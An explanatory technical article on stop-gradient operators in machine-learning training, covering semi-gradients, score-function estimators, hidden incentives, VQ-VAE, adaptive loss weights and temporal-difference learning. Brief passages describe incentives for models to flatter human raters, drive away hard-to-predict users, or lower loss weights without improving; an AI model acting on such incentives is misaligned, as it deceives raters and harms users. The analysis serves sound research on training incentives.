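# Stop-gradients in training objectives: how blocking gradient flow changes a model's incentives

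## What is a stop-gradient, and in what sense does training give a model incentives?

A stop-gradient is an operation used in training machine-learning models. It leaves a quantity's value unchanged but makes the training procedure treat it as a constant, so training does not adjust the model in order to change that quantity. Researchers use stop-gradients mostly where part of a model's training signal comes from the model itself. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) lists self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, among the main examples.

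A neural network is a large nested function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, which the notation here lumps together as θ. Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a beginner's guide to a widely used training library, divides a training step into two passes. In the forward pass the network turns an input into an output, and the software computes the loss from it. In the backward pass the software works back from the loss to the parameters, collecting derivatives by the chain rule as it goes. This is backpropagation. It yields the gradient, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small way in the opposite direction:

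new θ = θ − (step size) × (gradient of the loss)

During the forward pass, the software records a graph of the operations that lead from the parameters to the loss, and the backward pass uses this graph to compute derivatives. A parameter may affect the loss by several routes through the graph, and ordinary backpropagation adds up the contributions from all of them. A stop-gradient on a route lets the value pass forward but blocks the derivative from passing back, so that route contributes nothing to the sum.

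### The operator

The stop-gradient of x, written sg(x), equals x in the forward pass and has a derivative of zero in the backward pass. JAX's version is called stop_gradient, and its example is squaring 3, which gives 9 with or without the operator, while the derivative is 6 without it and 0 with it. PyTorch's equivalent, *torch.Tensor.detach*, returns the same numbers detached from the computation graph.

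In most losses of interest, the parameters appear in several places, and the stop-gradient applies to only some of them. Shen and colleagues handle this by treating the parameters as two separate copies. They write the loss as O(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ stands for every appearance outside a stop-gradient and θ₂ for every appearance inside one. They then differentiate with respect to θ₁ only, holding θ₂ fixed, and afterwards set both equal to θ.

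- Value of the loss: O(θ, θ)
- Full gradient: ∂O/∂θ₁ + ∂O/∂θ₂, evaluated at θ₁ = θ₂ = θ
- Semi-gradient: ∂O/∂θ₁ alone, evaluated at the same point

When the code contains a stop-gradient, training follows the semi-gradient. This leaves out ∂O/∂θ₂, the blocked path's contribution to the full gradient.

In a simple example, training can adjust both a student's output, u = 0, and a teacher's output, v = 1, and the loss (u − v)² penalises disagreement between them. The loss is 1, and its derivative is 2(u − v) = −2 in u and +2 in v. With a step size of 0.1, one step along the full gradient moves u up to 0.2 and v down to 0.8. Adding a stop-gradient around the teacher's output changes the loss to (u − sg(v))². Its value is still 1 and its derivative in u is still −2, but its derivative in v is now zero, so the step moves u to 0.2 and leaves v at 1. The correction is no longer split evenly but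 made entirely by changing the student's output, which is better if the teacher was right.

When the student and teacher are the same network, as they often are, the teacher's output can change even with a stop-gradient on it. Suppose a single parameter w sets both outputs, with u = w for the student and v = 1 − w/2 for the teacher. At w = 0 the outputs are 0 and 1, as before. The full gradient counts both routes from w to the loss and equals −3, so w moves to 0.3. The semi-gradient counts only the route through the student and equals −2, so w moves to 0.2. That step also lowers the teacher's output from 1 to 0.9, because the stop-gradient removes the teacher's dependence on w only from the gradient calculation.

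The stop-gradient, sg, returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. A function that returns x for every x has slope 1 everywhere, while a function with slope zero everywhere returns the same value for every input. Ścibior and Wood (2021), in *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass*, note that no function on the real numbers has both of sg's properties, and warn that two expressions with equal values can therefore have different gradients. For example, x − sg(x) is always zero, but its derivative is one. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* uses this expression to pass a made-up gradient through a rounding step, whose true derivative is zero.

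A formula containing the stop-gradient operator, sg, gives a number to report and a separate rule for changing the parameters, and that rule need not follow the slope of the number. *Smooth markets* (Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes a loss that contains the operator as "not strictly speaking a function". The paper also proves that a suitable function with stop-gradients added can generate any smooth field of update directions, including ones that go round in circles. You can check the slope by hand. If you change θ slightly, recompute the loss and divide the change in the loss by the change in θ, the result matches the full gradient, however much of the formula is inside sg.

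### Freezing, averaging and leaving out

Freezing is the first of three devices that resemble a stop-gradient. "Frozen" is PyTorch's term for parameters that receive no gradients, usually because someone wants to retrain one part of a network and keep the rest. Frozen weights stay fixed until someone unfreezes them, whereas a stop-gradient applies to a quantity at one place in the loss, and the weights that produced that quantity can still learn by other routes, as w did above. A stop-gradient can also confine a loss to part of a network, which the JAX documentation suggests for cases where a different loss trains the remaining parameters.

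An EMA copy (for exponential moving average) is a second set of weights, θ̄, that trails behind the trained ones. After every training step the software updates it by the rule

θ̄ ← m·θ̄ + (1 − m)·θ

where m is a number slightly below 1. With m = 0.99 the copy closes a hundredth of the gap at each step. No gradient flows into the copy, so the update treats a target computed with it as a constant, just as it would treat a target inside sg. The difference is that the target comes from an older and smoother version of the network. The extreme settings show how the devices relate. At m = 1 the copy never moves and is simply frozen. At m = 0 it always equals the current weights, which amounts to a plain stop-gradient on the network's own output.

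Leaving a term out of the loss is different from blocking its gradient. Without v, the loss (u − v)² becomes u², which is lowest at u = 0, so training would not move the student in the example. With sg(v), the teacher's value still determines where the student moves. The two are equivalent only when the blocked quantity is a separate added term. A loss A(θ) + sg(B(θ)) trains a model exactly as A(θ) would, and B changes only the reported loss.

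### Gradients through random outputs

In the examples so far, the software could differentiate every step from the parameters to the loss. Many models instead draw their outputs at random, as a language model does when it samples each word, and a person or program then scores the result. Let p_θ(x) be the probability of output x and f(x) its score, with higher scores better. Training requires the gradient of the average score, E[f(x)], and there are two standard ways to get it.

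The pathwise gradient differentiates through the output itself. It requires a recipe x = g(ε, θ) that builds the output from the parameters and from noise ε that does not depend on them. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, give the usual illustration: a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. Then

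∇θ E[f(x)] = E[ f′(x) · ∂g(ε, θ)/∂θ ]

The factor f′(x) measures how the score would change if the output shifted slightly. This works only if both the recipe and the score are differentiable. He and Wu show that for common discrete variables, no exact formula of this kind holds for every differentiable f.

The score-function gradient leaves f undifferentiated. It changes the probabilities of the outputs:

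∇θ E[f(x)] = E[ f(x) · ∇θ log p_θ(x) ]

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) derives the method in two lines. The gradient of the average is the sum (or integral) of f(x)·∇p_θ(x) over all outputs. Since ∇p_θ(x) equals p_θ(x)·∇log p_θ(x), the sum can be rewritten as an average that sampling can estimate. The score f can be a black box. The "score" in the method's name is the statistical term for ∇log p_θ(x) and is unrelated to f, as *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) explains. The same paper notes that the method suits reinforcement learning without a model of how the environment responds to actions, where only samples of behaviour are available.

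The pathwise and score-function estimates can disagree on a single sample. Let x come from a normal distribution with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the score be f(x) = −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3. If the draw is x = 1, the slope of f is 4, so the pathwise estimate is positive and raises μ. The score-function estimate multiplies f(1) = −4 by (x − μ) = 1 and gets −4, which lowers μ, away from the best output. Over many draws both estimates average 6, so the score-function estimate is correct on average but noisy. Subtracting a constant baseline from f helps, and Mohamed and colleagues show that it leaves the average gradient unchanged. If the baseline is the mean score of −10, this draw's score of −4 is better than average, and its estimate becomes +6.

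Programmers usually compute the score-function gradient by differentiating sg(f(x))·log p_θ(x). Ścibior and Wood's version adds a term for scores that depend on θ directly. Training still raises the score despite the stop-gradient around it, because the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely whatever the reason for the high score. If an output scored well because it flattered the person rating it, the update reinforces the flattery, even though no derivative passed through the rater. Blocking the pathwise gradient through some influence on the world therefore does little by itself to remove the incentive for that influence if a score-function gradient still rewards its results.

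### Incentives present, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines incentives in terms of performance, so training can give a model an incentive even if the model doesn't want anything. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve the measured performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

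Krueger and colleagues' running example is a news recommender whose performance is measured by how accurately it predicts clicks. If some kinds of user are harder to predict than others, driving them away would raise accuracy, so there is an incentive to do so. A training procedure that doesn't account for how recommendations affect who comes back will hide this incentive. An outer loop, meaning a process around training that selects among several trained recommenders by their results, can reveal it again, and Krueger and colleagues found that this happens in simple experiments. The recommender may still not act on a revealed incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away.

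Moving v towards u would lower the loss, so the incentive to move the teacher is present with or without a stop-gradient. Under these definitions, the full gradient reveals that incentive and the semi-gradient hides it. In the version with a shared parameter, the teacher still moved towards the student, from 1 to 0.9, as a side effect of the student's learning. Krueger and colleagues allow for such cases by distinguishing hiding an incentive from prohibiting a behaviour, which "may still occur incidentally". In their account, a performance metric specifies only the ends, and the choice of learning algorithm helps to specify the means.

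A stop-gradient is part of the learning algorithm, so it changes what the update reinforces but not what would lower the measured loss. The two can point in opposite directions, as in *Cascading Circle Loss* (2026), a method for ranking legal documents by relevance. One term of its loss is −(r − s)·s, where s is a document's score, r is its target, and r − s is a weight that sets how hard to push the score. If r = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the term is −0.15. Lowering the score to 0.4 would reduce the term to −0.16, because the increase in the weight more than offsets the decrease in the score. The full gradient therefore pushes the score down, away from its target. With a stop-gradient on the weight, the derivative is −0.3 and the update pushes the score up, as intended. The measured term rises to zero by the time s reaches 0.8, so choosing between models by that term alone would favor one whose score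 stayed at 0.4.

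## What does training optimise once part of the loss is blocked?

In the ranking example from *Cascading Circle Loss*, training with the full gradient would settle at half the target score, where the measured term is lowest, while training with the stop-gradient reaches the target. So you can't tell where training will end from the value of a loss that contains stop-gradients. You need to find the stationary points, which are the settings where the update is zero, and check whether the updates lead to them.

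### One loss divided between parts of a model

The answer is easiest to find when stop-gradients give each part of a model a loss of its own. The classic case is the VQ-VAE, an image compressor from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). Its encoder turns each region of an image into a vector z. The model then replaces z with the nearest entry e in a learned list of vectors, the codebook, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the chosen entries. The loss has three terms:

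reconstruction error + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β·‖z − sg(e)‖²

Choosing the nearest entry is a discrete step with no useful derivative, so ordinary backpropagation cannot carry the reconstruction error's gradient to the encoder. The VQ-VAE instead copies the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output z, as if z and the chosen entry e were the same vector. A programmer can do this by feeding the decoder z + sg(e − z), the same method used to pass a gradient through a rounding step. The codebook then gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it needs its own loss term.

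The middle term moves each codebook entry towards the encoder outputs that selected it. The last term, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's outputs towards their entries and keeps them from growing without limit. Both terms measure the same distance. Suppose the encoder's output z is 1, the codebook entry e is 3 and the commitment loss's weight β is 0.25. Without stop-gradients, the terms would merge into 1.25·(z − e)², which gives z and e gradients of the same size, 5. With stop-gradients, the gradient is 4 for the codebook entry and 1 for the encoder's output. The loss is 5 in both cases, but with stop-gradients β sets the size of the encoder output's gradient relative to the entry's.

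The codebook can be trained without gradient descent because its loss is only the squared distance between each entry and the encoder outputs assigned to it. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the common alternative of setting each entry to a running average of those outputs, which works because the mean of a set of points minimises the total squared distance to them. This update ignores reconstruction error, so if a different position for an entry would give better reconstructions, any improvement has to come from the encoder and decoder adapting.

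Stop-gradients can also separate the training of parts that share layers. *FoAViS* (2026) studies a vision model that examines an image in a series of glances. One part, the policy, chooses where to look next. It shares its lower layers and memory with the part that performs the visual task. A stop-gradient keeps the policy's training signal out of those shared layers, so the policy can use their features but not reshape them. Without the stop-gradient, task performance dropped on all four datasets. *FoAViS* attributes the drop to the policy's choices becoming increasingly certain during training, after which the shared layers received rare, large bursts of gradient in directions unrelated to the task. A smaller policy head recovered most of the lost performance without any stop-gradient, as did a training target that kept the choices from becoming too certain. The paper therefore describes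 the stop-gradient as one option among several.

### Loss weights that training could lower

Blocking gradients matters more when one part of a model sets how much another part's errors count. Suppose a model has two tasks with losses of 1 and 3, and training minimises their weighted average. With equal weights, the average is 2. If gradients reach the task weights, training can push the average towards 1 by shifting weight to the task with the lower loss, without the model improving at either task.

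Swift and Psounis (2026), in *RAPID*, analyse this problem for a small language model that learns to imitate a large one. Their loss combines three objectives: predicting the next word, matching the large model's output probabilities and matching its internal activations. Each objective i has an adjustable number s_i. In the simplified version that they analyse, its weight w_i is proportional to exp(−s_i), the weights add up to 1, and the sum of all the s_i is added to the loss as a penalty. If gradients flow through the weights, the derivative of the total with respect to s_i is

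1 + w_i·(L̄ − L_i)

where L_i is the objective's loss and L̄ is the weighted average. In the two-task example this is 1.5 for the easy task and 0.5 for the hard one. A step of size 0.1 lowers the two s values by 0.15 and 0.05, which raises the easy task's weight from 0.5 to about 0.525. The average falls from 2 to 1.95 although neither loss has changed. When one loss is far enough above the average, its derivative turns negative and training actively raises its s_i. Swift and Psounis call this a "loss-evasion shortcut".

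They also point out a worse defect, which is that subtracting the same constant from every s_i leaves the weights unchanged but lowers the penalty, so the total loss has no minimum and can fall forever. To address both problems, they put the weights inside a stop-gradient, which they say guarantees stability.

Detaching the weights removes the shortcut, but the s_i keep falling. The derivative of the loss with respect to each s_i is then exactly 1, as Swift and Psounis derive, so plain gradient descent lowers them all at the same rate for as long as training lasts. The reported loss still drifts downwards, and the s_i never come to reflect the relative difficulty of the objectives. In the full method, the weights adapt only through a separate factor that compares each loss with its own running average. The drift doesn't harm the small model, because its update doesn't depend on the penalty.

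Redesigning the loss would also solve the problem. If the weights did not have to add up to 1, each objective would contribute exp(−s)·L + s, which is lowest when exp(s) = L. Lowering the weight further would increase the penalty s by more than it reduced the weighted loss exp(−s)·L. At the best s, the contribution is 1 + log L, which falls only when L falls, so training could safely use the full gradient.

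Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, detach weights in a model that answers questions about images. The model does part of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of words, and an extra loss trains those vectors to resemble the relevant part of the image. Vectors that receive more attention under the correct answer than under wrong answers get a larger weight. If h is a vector's error and w its weight, the full gradient of w·h has two parts:

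w·∇h + h·∇w

The w·∇h part reduces the error, while the h·∇w part reduces the weight, most strongly where the error is largest. Training could reduce the weight by making the model attend less to a vector when giving the correct answer, or more when giving a wrong one, without making the vector carry any more information about the image.

The model averaged 63.7% on five benchmarks with detached weights and 62.6% without detaching them. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to the shortcut, though benchmark scores alone don't show that the weights fell. They note that detaching removes only this loss's direct gradient through the weights. The weights still change because reinforcement learning on the final answers keeps updating the same parameters. In the terms introduced earlier, the stop-gradient hides an incentive to lower the weights but doesn't prohibit lower weights.

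Detaching can also change how a model settles on an explanation. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model to find the first mistake in a chain of reasoning, given only whether the final answer was right. After each step t, the model estimates the probability p_t that the reasoning so far contains an error. The estimate for the whole chain is p̂ = Σ w_t·p_t, with w_t proportional to exp(p_t/α), so the steps with the highest p_t get the most weight. If the final answer was wrong, training raises p̂.

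- Derivative of p̂ in p_t, full gradient: w_t·(α + p_t − p̂)/α
- Derivative of p̂ in p_t, weights detached: w_t

For a wrong answer reached in two steps, with estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 and α = 0.2, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, and p̂ is about 0.77. The full derivatives are about −0.09 and 1.09, so training lowers the first estimate and raises the second. With detached weights, the derivatives are about 0.05 and 0.95, and both estimates rise. The full gradient thus reinforces the model's existing guess about which step is wrong. That helps if the guess is right, but early in training it may well be wrong, and Jia and colleagues worry about such guesses reinforcing themselves. In their comparison, detaching raised the average F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on faulty and sound chains) from 62.46 to 64.31. Most of the gain came from two of the four test sets, and on one of the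 others it was only 0.16 points.

Jia and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions and for small enough α, the correct labels are the unique minimum of their loss. The stop-gradient doesn't change the loss's value, so this still holds. But, as they note, the theorem doesn't show that training reaches the minimum, so a general account of what training optimises has to start from the update.

### Where the update comes to rest

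A coin-tossing problem shows how far the minimum of the loss can be from the point where training settles. Suppose a fair coin is tossed until it lands tails, and f is a model's estimate of the average number of tosses. The first toss counts as one, and if it lands heads, the expected number of further tosses is the same as at the start. A single toss therefore gives the training target 1 + f·y, where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Heads comes up half the time, so the correct estimate satisfies f = 1 + f/2, which gives f = 2.

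If we train f on half the squared error, ½(f − (1 + f·y))², the loss is ½(f − 1)² for tails and ½ for heads, whatever f is. The average is ¼(f − 1)² + ¼, which is lowest at f = 1. Training with the full gradient therefore leads to an estimate of one toss, which has an average loss of 0.25. The correct estimate, two tosses, has a higher average loss of 0.5. With a stop-gradient on the target, the average derivative is f − (1 + f/2), which is zero only at f = 2.

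Training with the full gradient goes wrong because shrinking f makes the target less random and so easier to match. The loss contains this incentive under either training rule, but the stop-gradient keeps it out of the parameter updates.

Shen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call the stopgrad regression principle. It covers losses of the form

½·E‖f(x) − sg(T[f, y](x))‖²

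where x is an input, y a possibly random label, and T a rule that computes the target from the label and the model itself. The model must appear exactly once outside the stop-gradient, and it may appear any number of times inside. The target must be affine in the label, meaning that y enters only as a sum of terms of the form "something times y" plus something without y. There are also technical conditions, such as a finite loss, a continuous target and training inputs that cover the whole region of interest. Under these conditions, f is a stationary point if and only if, for every input that training covers,

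f(x) = T[f, E[y | x]](x)

The model's output must be a fixed point, meaning that it equals the target the model would generate from the average label. In the coin example, T[f, y] = 1 + f·y and the average label is ½, which again gives f = 1 + f/2.

To prove this, we change the model slightly, from f to f + εh, where h is an arbitrary function of the input, and hold the target fixed, as the software does under a stop-gradient. The loss then changes at the rate E[(f(x) − T[f, y](x))·h(x)]. For a given x, only the label is still random, and the target is affine in y, so we can replace the target with the one computed from the average label. (This step would fail with a target such as y².) At a stationary point, the rate must be zero for every h. If f differed from this new target at some x, then by continuity it would also differ near x, and an h concentrated there would give a non-zero rate.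 So f must equal the target computed from the average label everywhere.

This argument assumes that training can adjust the output for each input independently. In a real network, changing the output for one input also changes it for others, and an update can be zero because opposing errors cancel. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that finite networks and noisy updates may behave differently from their idealised case.

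In that idealised case, a full step along the semi-gradient replaces f with T[f], so training repeatedly computes the target and sets f equal to it. Starting from 1, the coin estimate goes to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and on towards 2. Temporal-difference learning, which trains a reinforcement learner's predictions on its own later predictions, has the same structure.

### Why a lower loss can mean a worse model

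The principle doesn't promise that there is exactly one fixed point. A rule T may have several or none. To see when the loss can settle the matter, Shen and colleagues split its value in two:

loss = ½·(average squared gap between f and its average target) + noise floor

The noise floor is the part of the loss caused by randomness in the labels. In the coin example it is f²/8. At f = 2 the gap is zero and the noise floor is 0.5. At f = 1 the gap and the noise floor are each 0.125, so the loss is 0.25. The wrong estimate, f = 1, has the lower loss because its target is less noisy.

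This cannot happen when the factor multiplying the label doesn't depend on the model, a condition that Shen and colleagues call additive label noise. The noise floor is then the same for every model. No model's loss can be below this floor, and a model's loss equals it exactly when the model is a fixed point. If only one model reaches the floor, that model is the only stationary point and has the lowest loss. Without additive noise, uniqueness needs a separate argument. The classical argument for temporal-difference learning is that applying T always brings two different estimates closer together, so T cannot have two fixed points. The coin rule also brings estimates closer, halving the distance between any two.

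Training may not reach a fixed point even when there is only one. Suppose a model outputs two numbers, a and b, whose targets are a − b and b + a. Both outputs match their targets only when a = b = 0. With stop-gradients on the targets, the loss ½(a − sg(a − b))² + ½(b − sg(b + a))² has derivative b in a and −a in b. From the point (1, 0), a step of 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1), which is slightly further from the solution. With very small steps, (a, b) circles the solution forever and the loss, ½(a² + b²), stays constant. Without the stop-gradients, gradient descent on the same loss would go straight to the solution, because the full gradient points directly away from it.

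No loss function has this circular update as its ordinary gradient. In a true gradient, the rate at which a's component changes with b must equal the rate at which b's component changes with a, because both are the same second derivative. Here the rates are 1 and −1. Shen and colleagues use the equivalent symmetry test for functions and find that four objectives for training image generators fail it. An objective that fails the test won't necessarily make training circle, but it lacks the usual guarantee that each small enough step lowers some fixed quantity, so convergence must be shown another way.

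### Training as a game

We can describe this training as a game between two players. In the two-copy notation from the previous section, O(θ₁, θ₂), the first player chooses θ₁ to make O small, taking θ₂ as given. The second player sets θ₂ equal to θ₁ after each move. At a stationary point, the first player can't reduce O by making a small change to θ₁ while θ₂ stays fixed. This point need not minimise O(θ, θ), because the first player's choice doesn't account for how θ₂ will change in response.

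In the coin example, a player who takes the target as given moves f from 1 towards the average target of 1.5, and once the copy has followed, the average target rises to 1.75. The full gradient corresponds to a player who foresees the copying and keeps f low to get an easier target. In the VQ-VAE, the players are the encoder and the codebook, each with its own loss, and each moves towards the other's current position. Foresight sometimes helps, and would have solved the circling example at once, but it can also be a way to game the target. Shen and colleagues point to self-supervised methods whose loss is lowest at collapse, where the network gives the same output for every input, and which rely on stop-gradients to avoid it.

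### Removing the stop-gradient in two kinds of model

MeanFlow, a method for generating images in very few steps, has the same flaw as the coin example when its stop-gradient is removed. Many image generators start from random noise and move it gradually towards an image, following a velocity v(t, x) that depends on the time t and the current position x. Following the velocity accurately takes many small steps. A flow map instead jumps from the position at time t directly to the position at a later time u. The model learns the average velocity f over the jump, which must satisfy

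f = v + (u − t)·(∂f/∂t + ∂f/∂x · v)

The term in brackets is the rate at which the average velocity changes as the starting point moves along its path.

Training uses sampled velocities because v itself isn't available. Each sample comes from a random pairing of noise with an image, and the samples equal v only on average. MeanFlow uses the sampled velocity in both places where v appears. In the second, the sampled velocity is multiplied by the model's slope, ∂f/∂x, so the amount of noise in the target depends on the model, as with f·y in the coin example.

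Shen and colleagues prove that the true flow map is the unique stationary point when there is a stop-gradient around the bracketed term. Without the stop-gradient, the true map is not a stationary point. They work this out for one-dimensional Gaussian data, where the derivative of the loss at the true map is positive in a direction that makes the map steeper. Gradient descent would therefore flatten the map, which reduces the noise in the target but makes the map wrong.

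They stress that the problem is MeanFlow's simplified loss and that "full gradients of correctly specified losses are entirely sound". A later version, improved MeanFlow, replaces the velocity with the model's own estimate in the second place it appears in the loss. That makes the label noise additive, so the noise floor no longer depends on the model.

MeanFlow's update is one of the four that fail the symmetry test, but Shen and colleagues prove that it still converges in their idealised setting. After training for a time τ, the learned map follows the true map for most of the jump and the untrained map for the rest. The untrained share shrinks as e^(−τ), falling to about 5% by τ = 3. They obtain similar results for improved MeanFlow and two other methods, but there they assume that earlier training has learned the velocities perfectly.

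Moving a stop-gradient can matter as much as adding one. Shen and colleagues tested two related losses, Eulerian and Lagrangian self-distillation, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They tested each loss with no stop-gradient, with the placement from earlier work, and with a "slim" placement that fits their theorem. FID measures how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

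| Loss and stop-gradient | FID, 1 step | FID, 100 steps | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eulerian, none | 34.3 | 4.9 | 64.6 |
| Eulerian, earlier placement | 122.0 | 5.8 | 50.0 |
| Eulerian, slim | 25.4 | 2.8 | 31.2 |
| Lagrangian, none | 291.9 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| Lagrangian, earlier placement | 25.3 | 2.7 | 41.0 |
| Lagrangian, slim | 47.6 | 2.7 | 26.9 |

The true flow map is known to be a stationary point of both losses, either with no stop-gradient or with the slim placement. The differences between those rows must therefore come from how well training reaches that point, which the theory of stationary points doesn't cover. There is no such result for the earlier Lagrangian placement, yet it gave much better single-step images than the slim one.

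Blocking gradients has a different effect in small recursive reasoning models, which apply themselves repeatedly to an internal state to improve an answer. Differentiating through every repetition takes a lot of memory, so developers often truncate the gradient by treating the earlier states as constants and differentiating only through the last steps. The correct answer doesn't depend on the model, so training can't make the target easier. Truncation instead removes information about how the earlier steps contributed to the answer.

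A simple recursion shows how much truncating backpropagation can shrink the gradient. If a state is updated by z ← z/2 + θ, it converges to z = 2θ, so the true derivative of the final state with respect to θ is 2. Differentiating through only the last step gives 1, through the last two steps 1.5, and through the last three 1.75. The truncated gradient has the right sign here but is too small, and with many parameters it can also point in the wrong direction.

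The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a low-level module that updates several times for each update of its high-level module. According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), HRM's developers used only the last state of each module for the gradient and treated all other states as constants. *Less is More* (2025) objects that this shortcut assumes the recursion has reached a fixed point. Its alternative, the Tiny Recursive Model, backpropagates through one full recursion, which consists of several low-level updates and one high-level update.

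The Tiny Recursive Model still blocks gradients, but in a different place. It runs several recursions without gradients to improve the state, then one with gradients. Training repeatedly teaches the network to move whatever state it has closer to the solution, so each recursion has a useful task even if it treats its starting state as given. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* notes that the Tiny Recursive Model was considerably more accurate than HRM. But it also replaced HRM's two networks with a single smaller one and used an EMA copy of the weights, so we can't attribute the whole difference in accuracy to the longer gradient path.

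*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) varied the length of the gradient path alone, in a 13.65-million-parameter model that learned arithmetic. The forward computation stayed the same, with four high-level cycles, and gradients flowed through only the last few. The researchers tested the model on numbers in the training range, 0 to 101, and on larger numbers from 102 to 201. These are the results with gradients through one low-level cycle per high-level cycle:

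| High-level cycles with gradients | Accuracy in range | Final accuracy on larger numbers | Best accuracy on larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.35% | 13.87% | 19.67% |
| 2 | 99.54% | 7.93% | 20.91% |
| 3 | 99.60% | 8.80% | 17.88% |

Going from one cycle to two removed most of the remaining errors within the training range, as you would expect if truncation discards useful information. It didn't clearly help with larger numbers, where the longer paths gave lower final accuracy and about the same best accuracy during training. Each setting used the same single random seed, so the differences on larger numbers could easily be chance.

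## Why do reinforcement learners treat their own predictions as fixed targets?

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of situations, called states, and collects rewards, choosing its actions by a rule called its policy. Choosing well depends on future rewards, so many agents learn a value function V(s), an estimate of the total future reward from state s under the current policy. This total usually multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

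One way to train V is to wait until the episode ends, add up the rewards and move V(s) towards the total. That target doesn't depend on the model, so the ordinary gradient is fine. But it means waiting, and the total includes the luck of every later step. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the model's own estimate for the next state instead. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the target is r + γV(s′), and the gap between target and estimate is the TD error:

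δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

θ ← θ + α·δ·∇V(s)

Here α is the step size. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. Sutton (1988) traces the earliest well-known use to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation. Sutton argues that such methods learn faster and predict better than conventional ones.

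The temporal-difference (TD) update is a semi-gradient step on ½δ², where δ is the TD error and a stop-gradient holds the target fixed. Shen and colleagues note that TD learning lacks additive label noise, so the true values do not always have the lowest loss, as in the coin example.

### Training on the full gradient

Without the stop-gradient, the update has an extra term:

θ ← θ + α·δ·(∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′))

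When the target is higher than the estimate, this raises V(s) and also lowers V(s′). The standard example of the problem is the A-split. Every episode starts in state A and moves with equal chance to B or C, with no reward. From B the episode ends with a reward of 1, and from C with a reward of 0. With no discounting, the true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

Let a, b and c be the three estimates, each free to take any value. The average squared TD error, added up over an episode, is

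½(b − a)² + ½(c − a)² + ½(1 − b)² + ½c²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives a = (b + c)/2, b = (1 + a)/2 and c = a/2. Substituting the last two into the first gives a = 1/2, so b = 3/4 and c = 1/4.

| Estimates | A | B | C | Squared TD error per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-gradient (the true values) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Full gradient | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

B always leads to a reward of 1, yet the full gradient settles on an estimate of 3/4 for B. If the estimates start at their true values and the step size is 0.1, a move from A to B gives a TD error of 1/2, so the full gradient raises A's estimate by 0.05 and lowers B's by 0.05. A move from A to C lowers A's estimate and raises C's by the same amount. Over many episodes the changes to A cancel, but B's estimate keeps falling and C's keeps rising until the updates from their own rewards balance these changes.

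The squared error thus creates an incentive to move later estimates towards earlier ones. This is the wrong direction because the later estimate is based on more information. By the time the agent reaches B, the coin has landed. It is like revising Friday's forecast of Saturday's weather to bring it closer to Thursday's. With the stop-gradient, only what happens after B changes the estimate at B.

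### What it would take to minimise the right error

Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, proposed gradient descent on a slightly different quantity, the mean squared Bellman residual. A state's Bellman residual is its average TD error over everything that could happen next. In the A-split, the true values give A errors of 1/2 and −1/2, which average to zero, so the residual is zero and there is nothing to fix. The squared TD error also includes the noise floor, which here is the variance of δ:

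average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The gradient of the squared average is hard to estimate because it is proportional to the average of δ times the average of δ's derivative, and both depend on the next state. Using the same sampled next state for both gives the gradient of the left-hand side, the average of δ², which is why B ended up at 3/4. An unbiased estimate needs two next states drawn independently from the same starting state, one for δ and one for its derivative.

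In the A-split, suppose the state drawn for the derivative is B. Half the time the state drawn for the error is also B, which lowers B's estimate by 0.05. The other half it is C, which raises B's estimate by 0.05, so the changes cancel on average. A simulator that can rewind makes it possible to draw both states, and in a deterministic environment one sample is enough because a second would be identical. An agent acting in the real world can't repeat the same step to get a second sample. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this the double-sampling issue.

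Even two samples don't help if the model can't tell some states apart. Suppose A is replaced with two states that look identical to the model, one of which always leads to B and the other always to C, and each episode starts in one of them at random. Nothing is random after the start, so the Bellman residual and the TD error are the same, and minimising either gives 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C. But the model's observations are exactly those of the original A-split, where the residual is lowest at 1 and 0. The learner therefore can't work out which estimates minimise the residual, however much of this data it has. I think this is a more serious objection than double sampling, because it applies to the goal of minimising the residual and not just to the difficulty of doing so.

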